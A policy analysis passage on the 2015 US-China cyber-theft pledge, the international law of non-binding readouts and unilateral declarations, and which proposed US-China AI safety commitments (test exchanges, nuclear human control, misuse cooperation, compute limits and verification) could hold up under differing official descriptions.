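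The promise followed more than a year of American pressure, described in *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai's brief for the Council on Foreign Relations. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army for stealing secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other firms. By the summer of 2015 the administration seemed ready to impose sanctions on Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials. Nine days before the summit, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's trip to Washington, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate.

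### Two lists, one sentence

The White House published its list of results as *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Both lists include a commitment that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. Their passages on the dialogue and the hotline also match.

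The negotiators almost certainly agreed on this text in advance. On other subjects, such as peacekeeping and wildlife trafficking, the White House wrote that the two sides "decided" where Beijing wrote "agreed," but on cyber theft both wrote "agree." The two governments still framed the issue differently. The White House listed it under "Strengthening Bilateral Relations," as a problem between the two countries, while Beijing listed it under "Global Challenges," next to climate change and the ivory trade.

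The versions that most people heard or read were less uniform. *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (American Presidency Project, 2015) contains both leaders' remarks, Xi's through an interpreter. China Daily's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the Chinese wording of the list beside the English. *Xi, Obama take aim at cybertheft* (Wu and Zhang, 2015) was the newspaper's report on the day.

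| Version | Purpose that makes the theft forbidden |
|---|---|
| Both lists, in English | "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" |
| Beijing's list, in Chinese | An advantage for "its companies" (其企业) or commercial sectors |
| Obama, aloud | "for commercial advantage" |
| Xi, aloud | None given |
| China Daily's news report | None given |

Taken literally, Xi's spoken promise was the broadest, since it would also forbid stealing missile designs. He probably did not mean to give up military espionage. But because the promise did not mention the purpose of the theft, it sounded like a general rule against hacking, which Beijing could use against Washington. Chinese officials had been calling American complaints hypocritical since 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American surveillance.

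The Chinese list also differs from the English in smaller ways. In the English text, the two countries work to "identify" norms for states in cyberspace, as if the norms already existed, while the Chinese text uses 制定, "formulate." The English text describes a hotline for "the escalation of issues," which in office language means passing a problem up to someone more senior, while the Chinese can be read as describing a line for handling problems that get worse. Nobody seems to have disputed either phrase, but the difference over the hotline could have mattered in a crisis.

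### Commercial or security spying

The pledge rests on the Obama administration's distinction between spying for national security, which every state could be expected to do, and stealing from private firms to help one's own firms, which was unacceptable. Obama said at the news conference that his government did not engage in such theft, so by his account the pledge required no change in US conduct. Beijing accepted the distinction and repeated it in agreements with Australia, Canada and Britain.

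The pledge is hard to apply to an actual theft. Segal and Laskai point out that it might not cover attacks on defense contractors or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, reports that hacking groups often took data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military and economic ends equally well. FireEye's investigators could not classify the spying without knowing what happened to the data afterwards.

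An American company can find out that somebody copied its files, and sometimes who, but whether the theft broke the pledge depends on the motive, and the thief's government holds that information. The two governments may also have understood the pledge differently. China's national security law, passed in July 2015, names economic security as the foundation of national security, so a Chinese official could regard stealing chip designs as security work and believe that he was keeping his president's word.

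### State or private hackers

The pledge also covers only theft that governments conduct or "knowingly" support. Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behavior of 1.3 billion people, which Obama said he completely understood. Obama asked instead that neither state sponsor the theft and that both enforce the law against private hackers.

In China the line between state and non-state hackers is blurred. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. They included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the company doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree.

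The first official talks under the understanding produced a disagreement of this kind, over hackers' theft of millions of American government employees' files from the US Office of Personnel Management. In December 2015 Xinhua reported that the two sides had discussed the case and that it had turned out to be a crime, not a state-sponsored attack (Chew 2015, *China Says It Wasn't Behind the Massive U.S. Government Hack*). Xinhua did not say who had investigated or whether the Americans agreed (International Business Times, *US computer breach hacking attack was criminal, not state-sponsored*), and a White House spokesman would not comment on the results of the talks. The American summary of the meeting omits the case. The theft was not commercial, so the pledge did not forbid it.

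A later American case complicates the word "knowingly." In March 2025 the Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. According to prosecutors, i-Soon sometimes broke into networks on orders from China's security ministries and sometimes on its own initiative, then offered the ministries what it had found. Most of the victims were dissidents, news organizations and governments, so the case is not evidence of commercial theft. But a ministry that buys files after they are stolen has arguably not supported the theft, and the 2015 text does not address such purchases.

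### The dialogue and the hotline

The two presidents also set up a high-level dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year. It was mainly meant to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with "malicious cyber activity of concern identified by either side." Because this wording covered anything either government complained about, the two sides did not need to agree on a definition.

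The hotline was for escalating problems in handling those requests rather than for emergencies. The two governments were slow to work out its details.

| Meeting | What happened to the hotline |
|---|---|
| Washington, September 2015 | The presidents agree to establish it |
| Washington, December 2015 | Officials decide to work out its scope, goals and procedures |
| Beijing, June 2016 | Officials agree on a work plan and a test before September |
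| Washington, December 2016 | Third and last session under Obama |

The accounts of the December 2015 meeting differ in emphasis. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), the hotline still lacked a scope. *Consensus reached on cybercrime*, a China Daily report (Chen, 2015), described a line that would connect ministers and vice ministers. The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) reported the work plan in June 2016, nine months after the presidents' announcement. By then the two sides were writing their results together, and the Justice Department released them as a "Joint Summary" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue*, 2016).

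The dialogue led to useful police cooperation. Officials agreed on what a request for help should contain and how fast to answer it, ran a tabletop exercise, and picked individual cases to cooperate on. Guo Shengkun, the minister who led the Chinese side, said in December 2016 that the dialogue had brought tangible results, according to CRI English's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016).

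None of this could show whether either state was keeping the pledge. An American who suspected the Chinese government of a theft had to ask that government for help in investigating it. Letting the complaining side define an incident works only when that side is the victim and knows that something has happened. But under the AI incident channel announced in 2026, the government that had the accident would have to choose to report it first.

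### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on Chinese conduct around the time of the pledge is a June 2016 study by FireEye. The company counted 262 cases since early 2013 in which one of the 72 groups it tracked had broken into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries.

FireEye then counted how many of these intrusions were active each month. Segal and Laskai report that the number fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported a 90 percent drop in two years and concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise. FireEye sold companies protection from hackers, so it had little reason to exaggerate the decline.

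The count is an imperfect measure of whether the pledge worked. It includes only break-ins detected by FireEye's investigators, its monitoring service or its customers' equipment. It also covers government victims and every kind of spying, so it doesn't isolate commercial theft. The monthly number can fall because victims remove intruders sooner, even if the intruders try just as often. Companies also tend to discover break-ins months after they start, so a count published in June 2016 would have missed some from that spring.

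FireEye also found that the spying had not stopped. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three of them breached four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them. Another group returned to an American software company it had first breached in 2012 and looked at files on a navigation project. In 2014 it had packaged files on the same project, probably to copy them out of the network.

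FireEye did not report seeing a trade secret leave the network in any of the corporate cases it describes from those months. In several, it saw intruders steal passwords, install hidden access or bundle files as if to send them out. The pledge forbids theft, so a Chinese lawyer could have argued that nobody had shown a violation. Most security professionals would find that argument absurd, since intruders rarely bundle a chip company's files unless they want to take them. Still, it shows how much of this activity could continue under a text both governments had agreed to.

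### Why the intrusions fell

The decline in Chinese hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi reached the agreement. FireEye therefore saw the agreement as one event among several and put more weight on American pressure, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and Xi's military reforms.

| Explanation | When it happened | Fit with the count |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment of PLA officers | May 2014 | Close, since the fall began within weeks |
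| Threat of sanctions | April to September 2015 | Fits the further drop before Xi's visit |
| The pledge | September 2015 | Too late to have started the fall |
| Military reorganization | From 2014, with a new cyber force on December 31, 2015 | Partial, since the largest step came late |
| Better concealment | Unknown | Would produce the same numbers |

The indictment best fits the timing of the decline, but one matching date is weak evidence. Xi's anti-corruption campaign was also under way by then, and it may have stopped some PLA hackers from selling secrets on the side. Concealment is the hardest explanation to rule out, because FireEye's numbers would have fallen in the same way if Chinese hackers had become more skilled and harder to trace while stealing just as much.

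The case for the agreement is that intrusions stayed low after the summit, when Beijing could have resumed them. Even Rob Joyce, the National Security Agency official who in 2018 accused China of breaking the deal, said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 (Reuters' *China violating anti-hacking agreement*). On this view, the threat of sanctions gave Beijing a reason to cut back, and the pledge let it do so with dignity, as part of a mutual promise rather than a concession. That is plausible, and it would mean the understanding held for perhaps two years. Segal and Laskai note, however, that Chinese attacks on other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, increased in 2015.

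### The return of theft, 2017 and 2018

In October 2017, the Trump administration and the Chinese government reaffirmed the 2015 pledge. The next month, the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. Prosecutors said the motive was commercial advantage and private financial gain. Private researchers had linked the firm to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. But prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese state, so the case did not establish whether China had broken the pledge.

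Other parts of the US government disagreed about whether China was complying. In the spring of 2018 the US Trade Representative claimed in a report that China had violated the understanding. In July the State Department said it was "monitoring" China's adherence and might seek more dialogue (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). The trade office had a reason to find a violation because it was preparing the legal ground for tariffs, while diplomats had a reason not to find one. There was no agreed test of compliance, so each could reach the conclusion that suited its work.

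By November several security companies had reported new attacks on American firms. Joyce said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, and C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) quotes him saying that he had seen Chinese behavior "erode over the past year." He also told reporters that compliance was not black and white. In December the Justice Department charged two men with breaking into companies that run other firms' computer networks. This time it made a much more direct accusation, saying the men had worked with a bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Both were out of reach of an American court.

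Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of Chinese commercial spying. Beijing may never have meant to stop. It may have been moving the work from the PLA's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security anyway, and received diplomatic credit for the lull during the move. Or it may have kept its promise while relations were good and broken it when Washington imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese technology companies.

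The difference matters for any later understanding because the pledge was a deception under the first explanation and a bargain that lapsed under the second. Outsiders can't tell from the record of intrusions which explanation is right. They also can't date the end of the restraint, as each side could when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 or when Reagan's air force equipped its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles. Joyce's "past year" is about as precise a date as the public evidence provides.

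## Do two different readouts create any legal obligation?

American officials accused China in 2018 of breaking the cyber pledge, but the United States did not bring a legal claim and would have struggled to build one. A government can bind itself under international law through public statements, without a signature or a reply from anyone, but only if it intends to take on a legal duty. Judges infer that intent from the text and the circumstances, and two separate readouts usually provide little evidence of it.

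### Promises a state makes alone

France tested nuclear weapons in the air over the South Pacific until 1974. Australia and New Zealand sued in 1973. France refused to take part in the case, but its officials kept talking about the tests in public. In June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. In a note to New Zealand, France added that the coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last. In July President Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference that this round would be the last. In October the defense minister ruled out atmospheric tests in 1975 and agreed, when someone pointed it out, that he had left out "in the normal course of events."

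In September, before the defense minister's October remarks, Australia's attorney general told the Senate that the French statements so far gave Australia nothing in legal terms. In December the International Court of Justice (1974), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that the statements as a whole did bind France. It held that a public declaration binds a state that intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the declaration or gives anything in return. It also held that it had to form its own view of what France meant, whatever Australia thought. The court ended the case because France's commitment to stop gave Australia what it wanted.

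The judges added that they should read statements restricting a state's freedom narrowly. Many lawyers have doubted that France meant to bind itself, and in 1986 a chamber of the same court limited the ruling. Mali's president had told a news agency that his country would accept a mediation commission's findings on its border with what is now Burkina Faso. The chamber held that this remark did not bind Mali, because nothing had stopped the two countries from making a formal agreement. France had been in a different position, since it could hardly negotiate terms with Australia without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful. That reasoning counts heavily against finding obligations in American and Chinese readouts, which the two governments write just after meetings where they could have made a formal agreement.

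The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out when a state's declaration binds it in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). The declaration must be clear and specific, and it must come from someone with authority to speak for the state, such as a president or foreign minister. The state may not revoke it arbitrarily, especially if others have relied on it. A declaration creates no obligation for another state unless that state clearly accepts it. The White House's announcement in May 2026 that China would buy $17 billion of farm goods a year therefore could not by itself bind China.

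The 1991 announcements on short-range nuclear weapons come closer to the French case because Bush and Gorbachev each spoke in public, as president, about what his own country would do. Russia's foreign ministry later called the promises gestures of goodwill that it had no duty to keep. A court might have disagreed, but no court had the power to hear the question.

### Texts that two governments share

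In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and issued a joint communiqué about their disputes, including one over rights to the Aegean seabed. According to the communiqué, quoted in *Separate Opinion of Judge Tarazi*, they "decided" that their problems should be resolved peacefully by negotiation, and the seabed dispute "by the International Court at The Hague." Greece took this as consent to a lawsuit and filed one alone in August 1976.

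In the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case (Jurisdiction of the Court)* (1978), the International Court of Justice accepted that a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement, whatever its form. But it read the communiqué issued by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers alongside what the two governments had told each other before and after the meeting, when Turkey had spoken only of going to the Court jointly, once the two sides had negotiated the terms. Although both prime ministers had issued the same text, the Court concluded that it did not commit Turkey to what Greece thought Turkey had promised, and found by 12 votes to 2 that it had no jurisdiction.

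Bahrain and Qatar had a similar dispute over islands and seabed, with Saudi Arabia mediating. In December 1990 the three foreign ministers signed a paper in Doha headed "Minutes," which Bahrain later argued was only a record of negotiations. In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held that it was an international agreement because it listed commitments that the governments had accepted. Bahrain's foreign minister said he had meant to sign only a political statement, but the court answered that he could not say so after signing such a text.

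A draft of the minutes, which were in Arabic, let "either" party go to the Court, but Bahrain insisted on changing this to "the two parties." Bahrain said the new phrase meant both together, while Qatar said it meant each of them. In 1995 the judges sided with Qatar, 10 to 5. A state that leaves a phrase ambiguous in a binding text therefore risks having a court decide what it means.

States' later conduct also helps show whether a text binds them. Gabon claimed a border with Equatorial Guinea based on a convention that it said the two presidents had signed in 1974. It first produced a photocopy in 2003. The International Court of Justice (2025) found some signs in the text that the two countries might have meant to bind themselves, but they had never applied it and had kept negotiating for decades as if they had no treaty. The court ruled against Gabon on this point by 14 votes to 1, according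 to *The ICJ rules on land and maritime dispute*, a summary by the law firm Fietta.

| Dispute | What the governments produced | Binding? | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear tests, 1974 | Public statements by one side | Yes | Clear, repeated words about France's own conduct |
| Aegean seabed, 1978 | One joint communiqué | Not as consent to the lawsuit | Turkey had spoken only of going to court jointly |
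| Mali's border, 1986 | A president's remark to a news agency | No | The two countries could have made an agreement |
| Qatar and Bahrain, 1994 | Signed minutes | Yes | A list of accepted commitments |
| Gabon's border, 2025 | A disputed text from 1974 | No | Neither side had applied it |

Two separate documents can also form one agreement if the governments address them to each other. In May 2026 a tribunal found that Britain and Rwanda had changed their binding asylum agreement through diplomatic notes. International Arbitration's *Rwanda v. UK* (2026) highlights the legal consequences of one word in the correspondence, "acceptable." Spoken statements can also be binding. In 1933 the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that Norway was bound by its foreign minister's oral assurance to a Danish diplomat about Greenland. So something Trump and Xi said to each other in private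 could in principle bind their countries, and the readouts would then be evidence of it. But readouts are not an exchange of notes, because each government addresses its own to the public.

### How judges read a text

Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the rules for interpreting treaties. China is a party to the Convention and the United States is not, but this makes little difference because, as the International Court of Justice repeated in 2025, these articles reflect customary law, which also applies to states outside the Convention.

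Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reader interprets a treaty in good faith, starting from the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The reader also considers what the parties later agreed about the treaty and how they both applied it. A term takes a special meaning if the parties intended one. Article 32 allows the reader to consult drafts and the circumstances of the negotiation to confirm a meaning, or to find one when the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

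Article 33 covers treaties in more than one language. Each authentic text, meaning a language version the parties accept as legally authoritative, counts equally unless they agree that one prevails. The reader presumes that the terms mean the same in every version. If Articles 31 and 32 don't resolve a difference in meaning, the reader adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose.

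This rule doesn't help with two readouts, because they are not versions of one text. In the 1979 dispute over "acknowledges" and 承认, both governments had at least adopted both versions.

Under Article 31, the context of a treaty includes a paper that one party produced in connection with it, if the other party accepted the paper as related to the treaty. In SALT I, a statement that the Soviet negotiator confirmed meets that standard, but the American statement on heavy missiles does not, because he never accepted it.

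### One sentence, tested

The sentence on the next exchange in the dialogue is the only AI sentence from the September 2026 summit that gives a date, so it is a good candidate for a legal duty. The exchange "will occur by November 2026" in Washington's list and "will occur in November 2026" in Beijing's.

Neither version is a binding declaration on its own. Each is public and official, but "will occur" reads more like a forecast than a commitment. France could stop its nuclear tests by itself, but neither Washington nor Beijing can hold a bilateral meeting alone or oblige the other to attend. "Exchange" is also vague enough to cover a few minutes between the presidents. A judge who had to read the sentence restrictively would probably find no obligation in it.

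Taken together, the two versions are good evidence that the governments agreed on something, but they do not show that the agreement was legally binding. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the International Law Commission's current work on this question, under which the answer depends on the participants' common intention. If they don't state that intention, it has to be inferred from all the evidence together. Here, neither list has signatures, a clause on when it takes effect, or a way to settle disputes. The word "will" is also weak evidence of a duty, since British drafters, for example, keep "shall" for treaties and use "will" in non-binding memoranda.

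The two governments' later conduct could still decide whether an obligation exists. If November passed without a session and Beijing protested that Washington had violated international law, that would suggest Beijing thought both sides were bound. A complaint about bad faith would be much weaker evidence of that.

If a court did find a binding agreement, it could easily reconcile the two prepositions, because a session during November could satisfy both versions and drafts could settle any remaining doubt. "SI" and "AI" would also be easy, since Washington has said publicly that it uses the terms for the same thing. "Incident" would be much harder, because both readouts use the word without defining it and the court would have no agreed meaning to find.

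A sentence that appears in both readouts makes it clearer what the governments agreed to, but has little effect on whether they are legally bound by it. Greece and Turkey issued identical text, but it did not commit Turkey to the lawsuit. France was bound by its own statements, although no other government had issued matching ones.

The International Law Commission has not finished addressing cases where only one government considers a document non-binding. Its drafting committee noted that participants may have different intentions or attach different meanings to the same term, but left such cases to a later commentary. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* reports that the list of signs for judging whether a document is binding is due next year.

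### What Washington has to tell Congress

American law has its own tests for what counts as an international agreement. The State Department's regulation, in eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), requires at least two parties who intend to be legally bound, a subject of some significance, and language precise enough to enforce. It gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of wording that is too vague. Form matters less, and even an oral deal can qualify. Under these criteria, the department's lawyers would almost certainly classify the November sentence as non-binding.

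The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required presidents to report binding agreements to Congress if they had not sent them to the Senate, but it did not cover non-binding ones. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, amendments that took effect on September 19, 2023, extended the requirement to "qualifying non-binding instruments." These are non-binding understandings with foreign governments or other foreign entities that could significantly affect American foreign policy, or that a senior member of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing.

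The September understanding seems to fit the first category because it is a new initiative with a major rival and interests the public. But the regulation has an exception for readouts. If officials record the general outcomes of a senior meeting and publish them within 30 days, the department usually will not submit them to Congress. The White House posted its fact sheet the day after the talks.

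A committee letter gets around that exception, and the committee's top minority member can send one without the majority's support. In April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the top minority member of the Senate committee asked for the text behind an announced deal with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The department then handed over diplomatic notes the two governments had exchanged. A similar letter about the AI understanding might show whether Washington and Beijing had a common draft in September, which outsiders can now only infer.

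The reporting duty does not cover instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, even if a committee asks, so an incident channel run by the military could stay out of the reports. It is also unclear whether officials must write down an oral non-binding understanding, as they must with a binding one.

Compliance has also been uneven. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, notes that the State Department reported 311 instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, of which 88 were non-binding and 90 reached Congress late. In August 2026, a federal court let most of a lawsuit over late and missing publications go ahead. Transparency is also "not the same as consent" (Cato Institute, 2026), and even a timely report gives Congress no vote.

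### Is anything lost without a binding text?

The American government told the International Law Commission in 2025 that non-binding instruments give it flexibility to record shared understandings with few procedural requirements. Hollis agrees that they are quicker to conclude and that a government can usually end them at once. But a government that breaks one faces no legal sanction, and there is no binding way to settle the dispute.

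In 1989, Moscow admitted that its radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty, which set a definite obligation. When Washington complained in 2004 about the promises of 1991, Moscow answered that there was no obligation to violate. The comparison is imperfect, because Gorbachev wanted better relations in 1989 and satellites could see the radar. But Moscow could give its 2004 answer only because the 1991 promises were never put in a signed agreement.

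A binding text between the United States and China would add only limited assurance. The United States withdrew its general consent to lawsuits at the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, and the People's Republic has never given such consent, so neither could sue the other there without a special agreement. Britain had a registered treaty with China on Hong Kong, but in 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed it as a historical document with no practical significance.

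Even without a treaty, an injured government can cancel meetings, impose lawful sanctions or end its own restraint, which it never had a legal duty to continue. But it lacks an agreed basis for saying that the other side did wrong, which matters most when it needs to persuade third countries. A signed but non-binding paper that defines its terms would supply most of that basis, and the two governments could write one without Senate approval.

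## Which AI safety commitments can survive two descriptions?

How much text Washington and Beijing would have to agree on depends on what they promise. A promise to send the other side a document about testing needs almost no shared text, but a promise not to train a model above a certain size works only if both governments use the same number. Earlier understandings suggest four questions to ask about any proposed commitment.

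- Can the rival observe compliance for itself? American satellites could count Soviet silos but not the warheads in a ship's magazine.
- Does the promise need a shared definition or number? The 1972 missile limits ran into trouble over the word "heavy."
- How many companies have to carry it out? Beijing could leave its farm purchases to "businesses" because businesses do the buying.
- How fast does a breach do harm? If the harm comes slowly, there is time to complain and put things right.

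The table applies them to five commitments that officials or researchers have proposed. The answers are judgments, and the evidence for some is thin.

| Commitment | Can the rival observe it? | Shared definition or number? | Who carries it out? | Speed of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | Yes, it receives the documents | Hardly any | A few laboratories and institutes | Slow |
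| Human control of nuclear decisions | No | A short phrase | The armed forces | Minutes, but only in a crisis |
| Action against misuse by non-state groups | Partly | Yes, for "non-state" and "misuse" | Developers, cloud firms, websites | Days to months |
| Limits on the most capable systems | Large data centers only | Yes, an exact number | Few firms now, more later | Months for training, hours after release |
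| Incident channel | Only the warnings that arrive | Yes, a list of triggers | Every major developer | Hours to days |

### Exchange of test methods

An exchange of testing methods can easily survive two different official descriptions. Neither government has to rely on the other's restraint, because each sees what it receives and can stop sending if it receives nothing.

Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), though China's public summary did not list the subject. The article also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Some of this information is already public. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear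 Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania policy center, points out that AI's commercial origins make its testing practices easier to cite in an agreement than those of secret weapons programs.

The two governments would certainly describe the exchange differently. Bessent said in May that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world" (quoted in Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). Xi called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. Each man could describe the same documents in his own way. The difference would matter if one government tried to turn the methods into a standard that companies everywhere had to meet. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that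 dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

The bigger risk is in the documents themselves. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains questions about building weapons, and a laboratory that knows a rival's test can train a model to pass it. Governments would probably exchange general procedures and withhold the questions, making the exchange safe but not very informative.

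### Human control of nuclear decisions

Neither government can check whether the other keeps people in charge of its nuclear launches. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, and that agreements to limit AI in this area are therefore unlikely. No nuclear power would let a rival's inspector read its launch software, and an inspector who did read it would not know whether it was changed afterward.

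The Lima sentence has held up, as far as anyone can tell, because neither side has much reason to break it. A leader who let software launch missiles would give up power and endanger his own country. Perry World House notes that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow, though they have not formally committed to renouncing it. Beijing can also look to American law. Section 1638 of the 2025 defense authorization act calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Congress could repeal that section, but the repeal would be public.

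The narrow wording of the Lima sentence probably helped too. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul on military AI, 60 of about 100 countries had promised human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported. China may have found Lima's narrower promise easier to make, or preferred to make it to one president rather than to a conference.

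Washington has since claimed a far broader understanding. On November 20, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He put the promise in three ways in one interview:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes."
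- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions."
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These require different things. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor, which would break a rule about "any" decision but probably not one about "major" operations. Beijing has published none of the three. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no agreed mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The ministry's account does include Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence," which Xinhua's report that day left out.

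The Lima sentence can survive two descriptions because both governments published the same few words and then described them as they liked. Bessent's promise has no shared text, so if a Chinese drone unit someday attacks without a human decision, Washington's grievance will rest on a promise that Beijing never acknowledged.

Two proposals would add to Lima without requiring inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, from APLN, an Asia-Pacific network of nuclear policy experts, recommends that the two leaders reaffirm the Lima principle and that their experts press for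 several layers of safeguards.

Officials now have a place to raise such ideas. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen on November 19, but their joint statement laid out no steps for managing those risks, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) reports that negotiators in a larger forum, the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had already failed to agree on a final document, even after deleting every mention of AI from their draft.

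### Misuse by non-state groups

Both publics dislike terrorists and hackers, so cooperation against them looks easy for each government to justify at home. During the May summit, Bessent promised a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." Fudan University observed that this shifted the conversation from military rivalry toward a threat both governments could accept as shared, such as a criminal gang using AI to attack the financial system.

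Beijing would find Bessent's sentence much harder to accept if it were read literally. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, including non-state actors. A protocol that kept capable models away from those actors would have to stop such releases, which spread Chinese software and cloud services around the world. Beijing could instead read the sentence as a promise of police cooperation. The two readings require different conduct, so they differ in substance.

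"Non-state" is also ambiguous. A White House memorandum issued before the May summit accused foreign actors, mainly based in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by distillation (training one model on another's answers). Washington may see the companies behind such campaigns as misusing AI, while Beijing is more likely to see them as competitors. In November, Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

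The two governments could agree to help each other with named cases, as their police did under the 2015 cyber understanding. This smaller promise would survive two descriptions because each government would see whether the other answered its requests, and neither would have to define misuse in general. It would do little about a group that downloads a model and is never noticed.

### Limits on the most capable systems

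Suppose the two governments agreed that no company would train a model with more than a set amount of computing until it had passed agreed safety tests. Washington could call this a national security measure, and Beijing could call it keeping AI under human control. But if Beijing's limit were ten times Washington's, Chinese laboratories could train some models without the tests that American laboratories would have to pass first, and the two governments would not have agreed on the same commitment.

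The limit would also need verification, meaning ways for each side to check whether the other is keeping it, because a country that holds back alone may fall behind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, divide the work in two. Inspectors would have to confirm that the computing a country declares is doing what the country says, and that the country has no large undeclared computing. The paper describes six largely independent ways to get evidence:

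- security features built into AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data center's power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

States could start using the three methods that rely on people with fairly little preparation. It is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how well they lie. The chip features and devices could eventually show much more, but according to the paper, states could probably get around them until engineers make substantial progress.

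#### Inspecting what a country declares

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments could send inspectors to data centers today, but that inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which combines surprise visits with destructive tests on sample chips and monitoring for deliberate deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible." *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is probably right, but the technology appeals to governments largely because it might let them avoid inspections.

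Checking where a chip is may be easier than checking what it does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares site visits, which are well established but invasive, with a newer, non-invasive method that measures how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough answer proves that the chip is nearby. This method only detects violations, so somebody still has to act on them.

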